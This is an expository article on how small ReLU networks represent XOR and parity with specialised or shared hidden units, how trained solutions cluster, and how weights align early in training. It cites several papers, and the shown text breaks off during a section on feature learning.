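# How neural networks allocate hidden units to conjunctions of input features

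## What one ReLU unit can compute and why XOR needs several

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple processing units. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers because, as Grosse explains in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, nobody knows ahead of time what their units should compute, so the network has to learn this during training.

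Much of what hidden units compute concerns conjunctions. A conjunction, or logical AND, is a condition that holds only when several input features take particular values at once, such as "first input on and second input off". A network may give a separate hidden unit to each conjunction its task depends on, or it may use the same units for several conjunctions. Reading a network's computation off its weights requires knowing which arrangement it uses, and neuroscientists face a similar question about recorded neurons. Researchers have mostly studied this in small networks on synthetic tasks, where they choose the conjunctions themselves. They most often use XOR ("exclusive or"), the function of two binary inputs that is true when exactly one of them is on.

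### The network and its training

The usual setting is a network with one hidden layer. Reduced to a single output, the formula that Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use for it is

f(x) = Σ_j a_j ReLU(w_j · x + b_j)

Here x is the list of inputs and j indexes the hidden units. Unit j computes a weighted sum of the inputs, w_j · x, and adds a constant b_j, its bias. It then applies the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the unit activities, each multiplied by an output weight a_j.

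A unit switches on where w_j · x + b_j = 0, which is a straight line when there are two inputs and a hyperplane when there are more. The weight vector w_j is perpendicular to this line and points towards the side where the unit is active. On that side, the unit's activity grows in proportion to the distance from the line. The line passes through the origin unless the unit has a nonzero bias. Because each unit is linear on either side of its line, f is made of flat pieces and bends only along these lines. The size of a weight vector means little on its own, because tripling w_j and b_j while dividing a_j by three leaves f unchanged. Theiss and colleagues list this among the symmetries of such networks.

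Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones over a set of examples, such as the average squared difference. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats the last two steps many times. Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, describes training a classifier by applying an input, updating the weights to reduce the output error, and repeating until the network classifies the training set correctly.

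A hard threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1, has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal for changing the weights. ReLU has a slope of 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. As Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021) note in *Logical Activation Functions*, an input that leaves a unit switched off produces no update to that unit.

### One unit as an AND

Suppose that the inputs are 0 (off) or 1 (on). A single ReLU unit can then compute the AND of any r inputs:

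ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_r − r + 1)

One ReLU unit can compute any single conjunction of binary inputs. To check that r inputs are all on, the unit computes ReLU(x_1 + … + x_r − (r − 1)). If all r inputs are on, the sum is r and the unit returns 1. If any input is off, the sum is at most r − 1 and the unit returns 0. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) states this as a lemma. If the conjunction requires an input x to be off, 1 − x replaces x in the sum. For example, "first on and second off" becomes ReLU(x_1 + (1 − x_2) − 1), which simplifies to ReLU(x_1 − x_2).

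A Boolean function maps binary inputs to true or false, and every such function can be built from conjunctions. The standard way is disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of conjunctions called terms. In DNF, XOR is "(first on and second off) or (first off and second on)". Every Boolean function has a DNF because one can write a term for each input point where the function is true, with each term specifying the value of every input.

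Grosse uses the same idea to show that one hidden layer is enough for any function of binary inputs. His inputs are +1 or −1 and his units have hard thresholds. To recognise the pattern (−1, 1, −1), he gives a unit the weights (−1, 1, −1) and the bias −2.5. Only the matching input activates the unit, because its weighted sum is 3 and a single wrong sign lowers the sum to 1, below the 2.5 needed. With D inputs, the network needs 2^D units, one for each pattern. Exactly one unit is active for any input, and its output weight stores the function's value for that pattern. Grosse does not consider this much of an achievement, since a network that large can memorise its training set without generalising from it.

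A ReLU unit that computes a logical function does so only on binary inputs. For an input of (0.75, 0.75), the two-input AND unit returns 0.5, which is neither true nor false. Ghoukasian and Kratsios therefore assign no logical meaning to their networks' behavior on non-binary inputs.

### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

No single ReLU unit can be active when exactly one of two inputs is on and inactive otherwise. Suppose ReLU(ua + vb + c) were such a unit, where a and b are the inputs (distinct from the weights a_j and biases b_j). Activity at (1,0) and (0,1) requires u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add to give u + v + 2c > 0. Inactivity at (0,0) and (1,1) requires c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add to give u + v + 2c ≤ 0, a contradiction.

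The argument uses only which inputs activate the unit, so it also rules out a unit that matches XOR's on/off pattern but not its exact values. No unit can be active on only the two "equal" inputs either, by the same argument with the inequalities reversed. Thresholding the unit's output does not help, because it only shifts c. Geometrically, (0,0) and (1,1) have the same midpoint, (½, ½), as (1,0) and (0,1), so no line can separate the two pairs, because the midpoint would have to lie on both sides of it.

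Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove a related statement for r inputs, requiring outputs of exactly 0 and 1. Since the unit must return 1 when any single input is on, every weight must equal 1 − c, where c is the bias. With two inputs on, the unit then returns 2 − c, which is at least 2 because c cannot be positive. The same calculation rules out an exact OR, but ReLU(a + b) is positive exactly where OR holds and is too large only at (1,1). Applying a threshold to the output therefore gives OR, but no threshold gives XOR. Lowe and colleagues use the sign of the result as the answer, with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −0.5 for OR and −1.5 for AND.

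Lowe and colleagues trace this limit of the single artificial neuron to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Networks with a hidden layer could already compute XOR, but according to the course notes *Breaking Through*, there was no broadly effective way to train them until the 1980s. Backpropagation then provided an efficient method for computing the slopes that gradient descent needs.

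### Two hand-built XOR networks

Two units are enough for XOR, and they can compute it in more than one way. O'Reilly's *Exercise Solutions*, an answer key to a machine-learning textbook, gives XOR both as "(A and not B) or (not A and B)" and as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". The formulas are logically equivalent, but they suggest different hidden units.

Consider "(A or B) and not (A and B)" first. With inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU version of it is

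f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a, b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

ReLU(a + b) is active at three of the four points and gives the same output at (1,0) and (0,1), the two inputs where XOR is true. It is a shared unit, meaning that it helps compute several input combinations. ReLU(a + b − 1) is the AND unit. It is active only at (1,1), and its only function is to cancel the 2 that the other unit produces there. Neither unit represents (1,0) or (0,1) individually.

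Now let the inputs be +1 or −1, with the label +1 for true and −1 for false. The label is then −x_1 x_2, minus the product of the inputs. A network without biases can produce it from four units, two with output weight +1 and two with output weight −1:

f(x) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(−x_1 − x_2)

| x_1, x_2 | ReLU(x_1 − x_2) | ReLU(x_2 − x_1) | ReLU(x_1 + x_2) | ReLU(−x_1 − x_2) | f |
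|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The output is twice the label, so halving the output weights makes it equal the label. Each unit is active at exactly one input point, and its weight vector points toward that point. ReLU(x_1 − x_2), for example, has weights (1, −1) and is active only at the input (1, −1). A unit is called specialised when its weight vector points toward one particular combination of features. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) discusses this kind of solution for a bias-free ReLU network, following earlier work by Jarvis and colleagues, and also counts four effective units when each is tuned to a single input.

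It would be easy to conclude that the coding of the inputs decides between the two designs, or that specialised units always cost more. Neither is the case. With inputs of 0 and 1 the formula "(A and not B) or (not A and B)" turns into

g(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

which *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) presents as a solution with the minimum number of ReLUs. One unit is active only at (1,0), the other only at (0,1), and at the two remaining points both are silent, which is correct because the target there is 0. The four-unit network needs its extra pair only because a label of −1 calls for a negative output at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and without biases no other part of that network supplies it.

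In the 0/1 coding, f and g have the same number of units and give the same outputs at all four corner inputs, so they fit a training set of those four points equally well. However, f has a shared unit and g has none. Their outputs also differ between the corners. For example, at (½, ½), f returns 1 and g returns 0. The function f is positive on a diagonal stripe that contains (1,0) and (0,1), whereas g is positive everywhere except on the diagonal a = b.

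Networks with different hidden units can compute the same function f over the whole plane. For example, adding a unit with an output weight of zero, or two identical units with opposite output weights, changes the activity in the hidden layer but not f. Theiss and colleagues show that networks with more units than necessary can implement exactly the same function even when the similarities between hidden responses to different inputs are nearly uncorrelated from one network to another. Which units a network has depends on training, and even for two-unit XOR networks, Theiss and colleagues obtained six distinct solutions in two families using gradient descent.

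### Parity and the price of one unit per term

The choice between designs matters more as the number of inputs grows. Parity, which is true when an odd number of bits are on, extends XOR to k bits. A DNF for parity needs 2^(k−1) terms because changing any one bit changes the parity. If a term left out some bit, flipping that bit in an odd input that satisfies the term would make the input even while the term still held, and the formula would give the wrong answer. Every term must therefore name all k bits, so it covers a single input. Exactly half of the 2^k inputs are odd, since each input can be paired with the one that differs from it only in the first bit, and each pair contains one odd input. The number of terms is 4 for three bits, 512 for ten, and 524,288 for twenty. A hidden layer with one unit per term grows at the same rate.

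Shared units avoid this growth. Let s be the number of bits that are on. Ghoukasian and Kratsios compute k-bit parity from k units that all read s and differ only in their biases:

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + ...

up to ReLU(s − k + 1). Starting from s = 0 the sum rises with slope 1. At s = 1 the next unit comes on and, with its output weight of −2, turns the slope to −1; at s = 2 another unit turns it back. The result is a zigzag that equals 1 at every odd count and 0 at every even one, and for k = 2 it is the network f above. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) arrives at the same number of units for inputs of +1 and −1 by linear algebra. The sum of N such inputs can take only N + 1 values, and N units plus a bias at the output provide N + 1 adjustable numbers, one for each value that the output has to match.

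The construction above shows that a one-hidden-layer network does not need exponential size to represent parity, so Grosse's claim, stated without proof, that a shallow network does cannot be right in general. Hard-threshold units do not need exponential size either, since k of them that switch on at s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with output weights alternating between +1 and −1, also compute parity. The size does become exponential when the network implements a DNF, with each hidden unit computing one term and the output only combining them. Even conjunctions do not strictly need one unit each, because a layer that tolerates small errors can compute far more ANDs than it has units.

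The smaller network is harder to interpret, though. When all ten bits of a ten-bit input are on, its units contribute 10, −18, 16, −14, 12, −10, 8, −6, 4 and −2 to the output. These add up to zero, the correct answer for an even count, but no single unit's activity separates odd counts from even ones.

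## The XOR solutions that small trained networks reach

Gradient descent finds both of the hand-built two-unit designs. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from different random starting weights and grouped the successful ones by the hidden units they learned.

The inputs were +1 or −1, and the label was 1 when the signs differed and 0 when they agreed. Both hidden units and the output had biases, and the output bias let the network give an answer even when no hidden unit was active. A sigmoid turned the output into a probability, so a positive output meant a prediction of 1. The loss was binary cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Each network was trained on all four input points at once for ten million steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. The analysis included only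 the 296 runs in which the loss fell below 10^−12.

### Six solutions in two families

Two networks may contain the same units in a different order or at a different scale, so raw weights are a poor basis for sorting them. Theiss and colleagues therefore described each unit by the direction of its weight vector, the distance of its boundary from the origin, and its output weight multiplied by the length of its weight vector. To compare two networks, they paired the units in the order that matched best, then used a clustering algorithm to group similar networks. This produced six clusters, each with a simple closed form. The table gives these forms multiplied by √2, which clears the square roots and makes every output +1 or −1 on the four points.

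| Type | Networks | Output × √2 | Inputs that activate each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 ReLU(x_2 − x_1) − ReLU(x_2 − x_1 + 2) + 1 | (−1, +1); all but (+1, −1) |
| 2 | 83 | ReLU(x_2 − x_1) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2) − 1 | (−1, +1); (+1, −1) |
| 3 | 25 | 2 ReLU(x_1 − x_2) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2 + 2) + 1 | (+1, −1); all but (−1, +1) |
| 4 | 34 | ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + 2) − 2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − 1 | all but (−1, −1); (+1, +1) |
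| 5 | 88 | −ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(−x_1 − x_2) + 1 | (+1, +1); (−1, −1) |
| 6 | 34 | ReLU(−x_1 − x_2 + 2) − 2 ReLU(−x_1 − x_2) − 1 | all but (+1, +1); (−1, −1) |

In type 2, before the multiplication, the weight vectors are (−1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2), the hidden biases are zero, both output weights are 1 and the output bias is −1/√2. Each unit responds to a different one of the two inputs whose coordinates have opposite signs. For the other two inputs, both units output zero, so the output bias makes the network's output negative.

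In type 4, both weight vectors are (1/√2, 1/√2), the hidden biases are √2 and 0, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is again −1/√2. The first unit is active unless both inputs are −1, and the second is an AND unit.

These are the hand-built networks with inputs and outputs coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Substituting a = (x_1 + 1)/2 and b = (x_2 + 1)/2 turns the type 4 entry in the table into 2f − 1, where f = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1), and the type 2 entry into 2g − 1, where g = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). Adding the entries for types 2 and 5 gives the four-unit network without biases, because their output biases cancel.

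Types 2 and 5 account for 171 of the 296 networks, or 58%. The other 125 networks each contain a unit that is active on three of the four inputs. That unit's weight vector still points straight at one input. In type 4, for example, it points at (+1, +1), as the AND unit's weight vector does, and the two units differ only in their bias. A unit's weight vector can therefore point at a single input without the unit being monosemantic, meaning active mostly on inputs of one kind.

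Types 1 to 3 form what Theiss and colleagues call the diagonal family, because their boundaries run parallel to the line x_1 = x_2 and their output depends only on x_2 − x_1. Types 4 to 6 form the anti-diagonal family, whose output depends only on x_1 + x_2. The types within a family differ only outside the square that has the four training points as its corners. Inside it, all three diagonal types compute |x_2 − x_1| − 1 in the scale of the table, and all three anti-diagonal types compute 1 − |x_1 + x_2|. The two families' outputs therefore differ inside the square, as those of g and f do, and the training data give no reason to prefer either answer.

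Of the 592 units in the 296 networks, all but two have weight vectors at 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees, the directions of the four input points. All but 19 have a boundary that passes through either the origin or the input point directly opposite the weight vector. The six types are those found in this sweep, and Theiss and colleagues do not rule out that another optimiser, learning rate or range of starting weights would produce others.

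### Extra units that leave the function unchanged

An XOR network with two hidden units needs both of them. Wider networks have extra units, and their weights can look much messier while the function stays exactly the same. The network f, which takes inputs of 0 and 1, is small enough to show how this happens.

*Rescaling.* Multiplying the weights and bias of the AND unit by ten and dividing its output weight by ten gives

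f = ReLU(a + b) − 0.2 ReLU(10a + 10b − 10)

At (1,1), the AND unit's activity rises from 1 to 10, but its contribution to the output stays at −2. The unit now has the highest activity in the layer and the output weight of smallest magnitude, so the two measures give opposite impressions of its importance.

*Duplication.* Copies of a unit can share its work in any proportions, as long as their output weights add up to the original one:

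f = 3 ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

Taken alone, the middle unit appears to work against computing XOR, because it lowers the output whenever either input is on. Deleting it raises the output at (1,0) from 1 to 3.

*Cancelling units.* A unit can enter the network together with a partner that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight:

f = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) + 5 ReLU(a − b) − 5 ReLU(a − b)

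Both new units are active only at (1,0), so each looks like a detector for "first on and second off", and their output weights are the largest in the network. Their contributions cancel, so deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one moves the output at (1,0) to 6 or −4. Removing units one at a time, a common way to measure their importance, would therefore rank these two highest.

ReLU allows more rearrangements because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two units with inputs z and −z can together produce a linear function, which other units can then absorb. Theiss and colleagues prove that every rearrangement in their catalogue adds the activity of new hidden units, repeats the activity of existing ones, rescales it, or does some combination of these. The rearrangements cannot remove the lines along which the function bends, so any rearranged version of f still needs at least one unit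 with its boundary at a + b = 0 and at least one at a + b = 1.

An informal forum report describes the same thing in trained networks. The networks used sigmoid units, which apply the squashing function described above instead of the ReLU, and had three hidden units, though two are enough in principle. In about 70% of 20 runs, one hidden unit could be deleted without changing any classification, so the network contained a smaller XOR network. In at least one of the other runs, two units computed the same logical function and each supplied half of the weight to the output. Deleting either one broke the network, and doubling the remaining unit's output weight repaired it. Twenty unreviewed runs cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that training can produce duplicated units that nobody built in.

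### Comparing networks by their hidden activity

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare two systems without matching up their units. Within each system, they take the dot product of the hidden activity vectors for every pair of inputs, which is large when both inputs strongly activate the same units. The table of these values is called a representational similarity matrix, and researchers use the correlation between the two systems' matrices to measure how alike the systems are.

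Three example networks take inputs of 0 and 1. The first is f. The second is f with a third hidden unit, ReLU(3b − 3a + 3), whose output weight is zero. The third is type 1 in this coding, 1 + 2 ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(b − a + 1). It also solves XOR, but f belongs to the other family.

| Pair of inputs | f | f with idle unit | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 0 | 18 | 2 |
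| (0,0) and (1,1) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | 2 | 20 | 2 |

The first two columns have a correlation of 0.08, although they come from networks that compute exactly the same function. The correlation is 0.99 for the last two columns, which come from networks that compute different functions. Without the idle unit, the correlation between f and type 1 is −0.03.

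Theiss and colleagues report both effects for their XOR solutions. They build their example in much the same way, by adding a unit from the opposite family to one solution, with an output weight of zero, then duplicating it and scaling it up. Such comparisons cannot include types 2 and 5 when the only inputs are the four XOR points. In these types, no two inputs activate the same unit, so every entry for a pair of different inputs is zero and the correlation is undefined.

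The problem grows with width. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for a given function and comparison matrix, adding units widens the range of correlations that rearranged networks can reach, up to a limit that is the same for every function. If the comparison matrix comes from another ReLU network on the same inputs, the upper limit is 1, whatever that network computes. If the inputs are in general position and there are at most one more of them than input features, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1 for any comparison matrix, including one from brain recordings. This last result doesn't cover XOR, which has four points in two dimensions, where the maximum is three. It does apply to images, which have far more features than an experiment usually has test inputs.

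A high correlation between a network and a brain area is weak evidence that the two compute the same thing, unless something else limits how the network could have arranged its units.

### Choosing the smallest weights

Small weights are one such limit. From all the rearranged networks of a given width that compute the same function, Theiss and colleagues select those with the smallest sum of squared weights and hidden biases. For f as written above, the sum is 10. Multiplying the AND unit by ten raises it to about 303, splitting the other unit into copies with output weights 3 and −2 to 24, adding the cancelling pair to 64, and adding the idle unit to 37.

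A unit's contribution to the function scales with the product of p, the length of its weight vector with the bias included, and q, the size of its output weight. Since p² + q² is at least 2pq, with equality only when p = q, minimizing the sum of squared weights and biases fixes the scale of every unit. For f, balancing both units lowers the sum from 10 to about 9.8. Minimizing the sum also removes cancelling and idle units, which add to it without adding to the function. Copies can remain if their output weights have the same sign, but at the smallest sum they don't change the similarity matrix. Each bend in the function then contributes to the matrix in proportion to its size.

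All six XOR types satisfy the conditions of this theorem, so for each type the smallest weights determine a single similarity matrix, whatever the width of the network. Other functions do not satisfy them. For example, a tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 equals both ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and the mirror image of that formula, with −x in place of x. Both versions reach the same smallest sum with different hidden activity, and with six or more units there is a continuous range of mixtures between them.

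The rule selects among networks that compute the same function, so it does not by itself choose between the six types. If all six keep the training-point outputs of their original closed forms, the smallest possible sum is 4 for types 2 and 5, which have one unit per input combination, and about 7.5 for the other four. These sums exclude the output bias, which has the same size in all six types. A preference for small weights across all networks that fit the data would therefore favour types 2 and 5.

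Training does not automatically apply the rule either. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and multiplying a solution's input weights and all its biases by the same factor greater than 1 always lowers it further. A loss below 10^−12 requires an output with a magnitude of at least 26 at every training point, compared with 0.7 in the closed forms. The loss did not penalise large weights, so the networks in the sweep ended with much larger output weights than their closed forms.

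*Loss surface of XOR artificial neural networks* maps the local minima of the loss for XOR networks, which are weight settings where any small change increases the loss. The number of minima grows rapidly with the number of hidden units and falls as an explicit penalty term gets stronger. These results agree in direction with the theorem of Theiss and colleagues, but they concern which solutions exist during training and reveal little about the activity inside them.

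### Several readings of one trained network

Even when a network's weights are known exactly, there may be more than one way to describe what they compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could test every possible subnetwork in isolation. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every unit in each of these subnetworks with a logic gate, by dividing the unit's activity into a range that counts as 0 and a range that counts as 1. On average, 536 complete labellings fitted each subnetwork.

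The label given to a hidden unit can depend on where its activity is thresholded. The unit ReLU(a + b) has activity 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it is an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1 and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. In the two-unit network f, only the OR label works, because the other unit is already an AND gate and XOR cannot be computed from AND alone. With more units, more combinations of labels work.

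Méloux and colleagues also started from two logical procedures for computing XOR and searched the network for units whose activity could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping internal values between inputs and checking that the output changed as the procedure predicted. Both procedures passed with a perfect score, in 159 different placements.

Ambiguity again increased with width. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled subnetwork. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of readings, as expected if a network with more to compute has fewer spare units.

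These counts depend on lenient tests. A subnetwork passes if it gives the right answers when run alone, which does not show that the full network relies on it. Some of the 85 may resemble the smaller XOR networks inside the forum report's three-unit networks, which can compute XOR but are only part of what the full network does. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest interpretation would resolve the ambiguity, since simplicity did not identify a unique one in their experiments. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the units an interpretation leaves out.

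## How hidden units turn towards particular input combinations

In the XOR networks that Theiss and colleagues trained, almost every hidden unit ended with its weight vector pointing at one of the four input points. Gradient descent can produce this pattern early in training, before the network fits the data, if all the weights start close to zero. Researchers call this small-initialisation training, or the rich regime.

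### The pull on a unit while the output is near zero

Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the loss be 2 log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is twice the binary cross-entropy. How strongly a training example changes the weights depends on how steeply the loss varies with the output f(x). The size of this slope is 2 / (1 + exp(y f(x))), which equals 1 for every example when f(x) = 0 and is below 0.1 once the network classifies an example correctly with an output of magnitude 3. Examples therefore count equally at the start, and later the ones the network still gets wrong count most.

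While all outputs stay near zero, a gradient step of size η changes a unit with weight vector w and output weight a as follows:

change in w = η a × average of y x over the examples with w · x > 0

change in a = η × average of y ReLU(w · x)

Both averages divide by the total number of training examples, so an example on which the unit is inactive counts as zero. The squared error ½(f(x) − y)² gives the same rule, because its slope at f(x) = 0 is also −y. No other unit's weights appear in either line. Units influence each other only through the output f(x), so while the output is negligible, each unit moves independently of the others.

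The two lines also imply that a² and the squared length of w change by the same amount in one small step, so their difference stays constant. If |a| starts at least as large as the length of w, the output weight a can reach zero only if w is also zero, so its sign stays fixed during training.

### A worked example on XOR

In this example, the inputs x_1 and x_2 are each +1 or −1, and the label is −x_1 x_2. A hidden unit has no bias, a fixed output weight a = 1, and initial input weights w = (0.6, −0.2). Training updates w with step size 1.

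At the start, the unit is active on (1, 1), where its weighted sum is 0.4, and on (1, −1), where the sum is 0.8. The labels are −1 and +1, so label times input gives (−1, −1) and (1, −1). These add up to (0, −2), and dividing by the four training examples gives an update of (0, −0.5). With the new weights, (0.6, −0.7), the unit is inactive on (1, 1) but active on (−1, −1), which has label −1 and contributes (1, 1). The unit is still active on (1, −1), which again contributes (1, −1), so the next update is (0.5, 0).

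| Step | w | Active inputs | Update | Angle between w and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, −0.2) | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (0, −0.5) | 27° |
| 1 | (0.6, −0.7) | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0) | 4° |
| 2 | (1.1, −0.7) | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (0, −0.5) | 13° |
| 3 | (1.1, −1.2) | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0) | 2° |
| 4 | (1.6, −1.2) | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (0, −0.5) | 8° |

The updates keep alternating, and each pair of them adds (0.5, −0.5). The unit turns into a detector of "first positive, second negative".

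The difference w_1 − w_2, which measures the lean towards (1, −1), rises by 0.5 at every step, from 0.8 to 1.3 to 1.8. The sum w_1 + w_2, which measures the lean along the other diagonal, only flips between 0.4 and −0.1. The input (1, −1) is active at every step and pulls the unit towards itself. Exactly one of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is active at any time. Both have the label −1, so the active one pushes the unit away, which corrects any lean towards it. Smaller steps make the flips smaller.

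The weights in this example are large to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real network, weights this large would soon make the output too large for the rule to hold. Multiplying the starting weights and the output weight by 0.001 leaves every angle in the table unchanged and makes the unit's contribution to the output a million times smaller.

The rule also covers biases. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) treats a bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In the worked example, a bias that starts at zero stays at zero because the two active inputs always have opposite labels, +1 and −1.

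### What decides which combination a unit gets

If the same unit has an output weight of −1, every pull changes sign. The unit then moves from (0.6, −0.2) to (0.6, 0.3), (0.6, 0.8), (1.1, 0.8) and (1.1, 1.3), turning towards (1, 1). A unit therefore turns towards inputs whose label has the same sign as its output weight.

A hidden unit's starting direction determines which of the two inputs that share the label it turns towards. These inputs are opposite points, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a unit without a bias can be active on only one of them, and the other contributes nothing to its gradient.

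| Output weight | Starting weights | The unit turns towards |
|---|---|---|
| positive | w_1 > w_2 | (1, −1) |
| positive | w_1 < w_2 | (−1, 1) |
| negative | w_1 + w_2 > 0 | (1, 1) |
| negative | w_1 + w_2 < 0 | (−1, −1) |

Even a very small lead of w_1 over w_2 grows. A positive unit that starts at (0.6, 0.5) points almost directly at (1, 1), but w_1 − w_2 is 0.1, so the unit is active on (1, −1) and the difference grows by 0.5 per step, as it does for any other unit.

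Random starting weights and signs place each unit in one of the four rows with equal probability. Like the hand-built four-unit network, any network without biases needs at least one unit in every row. The probability of covering all four rows is only 9% with four units, but 78% with ten and 99% with twenty. Four units can be enough in principle, but a wider network is much more likely to start with a unit in every row.

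The rule explains some of Theiss and colleagues' two-unit solutions better than others. In types 2 and 5, every unit has the output sign that the table pairs with its direction. In each of the other four types, the shared unit has the opposite sign. The early pull never produces this pairing in a unit without a bias, so these solutions must result partly from biases, larger starting weights or later stages of training.

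### Turning before growing

*Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to that field and its relations to deep learning, uses the term "early alignment" for the stage in which many units turn towards a few directions. In one of its examples, the units of a network trained from small initial weights point in only three directions after 3,000 steps.

Small starting weights leave time for this. How fast a unit turns depends on the ratio of its output weight to the length of its weight vector, and shrinking both by the same factor does not change the ratio. Growing to a useful size, on the other hand, takes longer from a smaller start. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) puts a number on the alignment phase, during which it proves that the weights stay small:

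T = log(1 / (√h ε)) / (4 n X_max)

Here h is the number of hidden units, ε the scale of the starting weights, n the number of examples and X_max the length of the longest input. Each tenfold reduction in ε lengthens the phase by the same amount. The proof assumes that inputs with the same label point in broadly the same direction, which is not true of XOR. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) considers the limit as the starting scale goes to zero. In networks with one hidden layer, units then turn instantaneously compared with how fast they grow, and can afterwards begin to grow one after another.

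*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) describes the training of a network of 50 units on points in a plane. The units start with small weights and point in all directions. By the end of the alignment phase, those that remain active have gathered around two directions, one for each label. Their weights grow only after this, and the loss drops sharply twice before it approaches zero.

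Some of the 50 units end up inactive on every training example, so they receive no further updates and don't contribute to the solution. XOR without biases avoids this problem because the opposite of every input point is also in the training set. Each unit is therefore active on one point of each opposite pair, unless its weight vector is exactly perpendicular to both.

### Amplifying weak random features

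With two inputs, a random weight vector is never more than 90 degrees from a useful direction for its output sign. But when the network has d inputs and only two affect the label, the cosine of the angle between a random weight vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Most of the unit's weight is then on inputs that do not affect the label.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Random Feature Amplification* that gradient descent can turn such a weak alignment into a strong one. Their data form four clusters centred at μ_1, −μ_1, μ_2 and −μ_2, where μ_1 and μ_2 are perpendicular unit vectors. The first two clusters have the label +1 and the others −1. Training changes only the hidden weights, and the fixed output weights are half positive and half negative.

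Within each cluster, examples scatter by at most about 1/√d in any one direction, which is no more than the typical starting cosine between a unit's weights and μ_1. A unit whose weights point slightly towards μ_1 is therefore active on clearly more examples from the cluster at μ_1 than from the cluster at −μ_1. For a positive unit, the average of label times input then has a component along μ_1 that does not shrink as d grows. The step size is large enough for the first update to outweigh the starting weights, so it raises the cosine from order 1/√d to at least a constant that does not depend on d.

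Most units are now active on their whole cluster and on none of the opposite one, but this alone does not make the network accurate. Frei and colleagues give the example of positive units that point along ±(μ_1 + 100 μ_2). These units separate μ_1 from −μ_1 perfectly but respond a hundred times more strongly to the clusters with the other label. The rest of the proof shows that each unit stays nearly perpendicular to the two centres with the wrong label. The trained network then behaves like the sign of |μ_1 · x| − |μ_2 · x|, which is the four-unit XOR network in rotated coordinates.

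The theorem holds even if a small fraction of the training labels are wrong. It covers only 1 + 1/(4α) steps, where α is the step size. Because the clusters are tight, the number of examples it requires hardly depends on d.

### Finding features, then growing them

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a harder version in which each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 at random and the label is −x_1 x_2. The d − 2 irrelevant inputs are now as large as the relevant ones, so they almost entirely determine when a typical unit is active at the start of training. Both layers train together by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a batch of examples instead of the whole data set.

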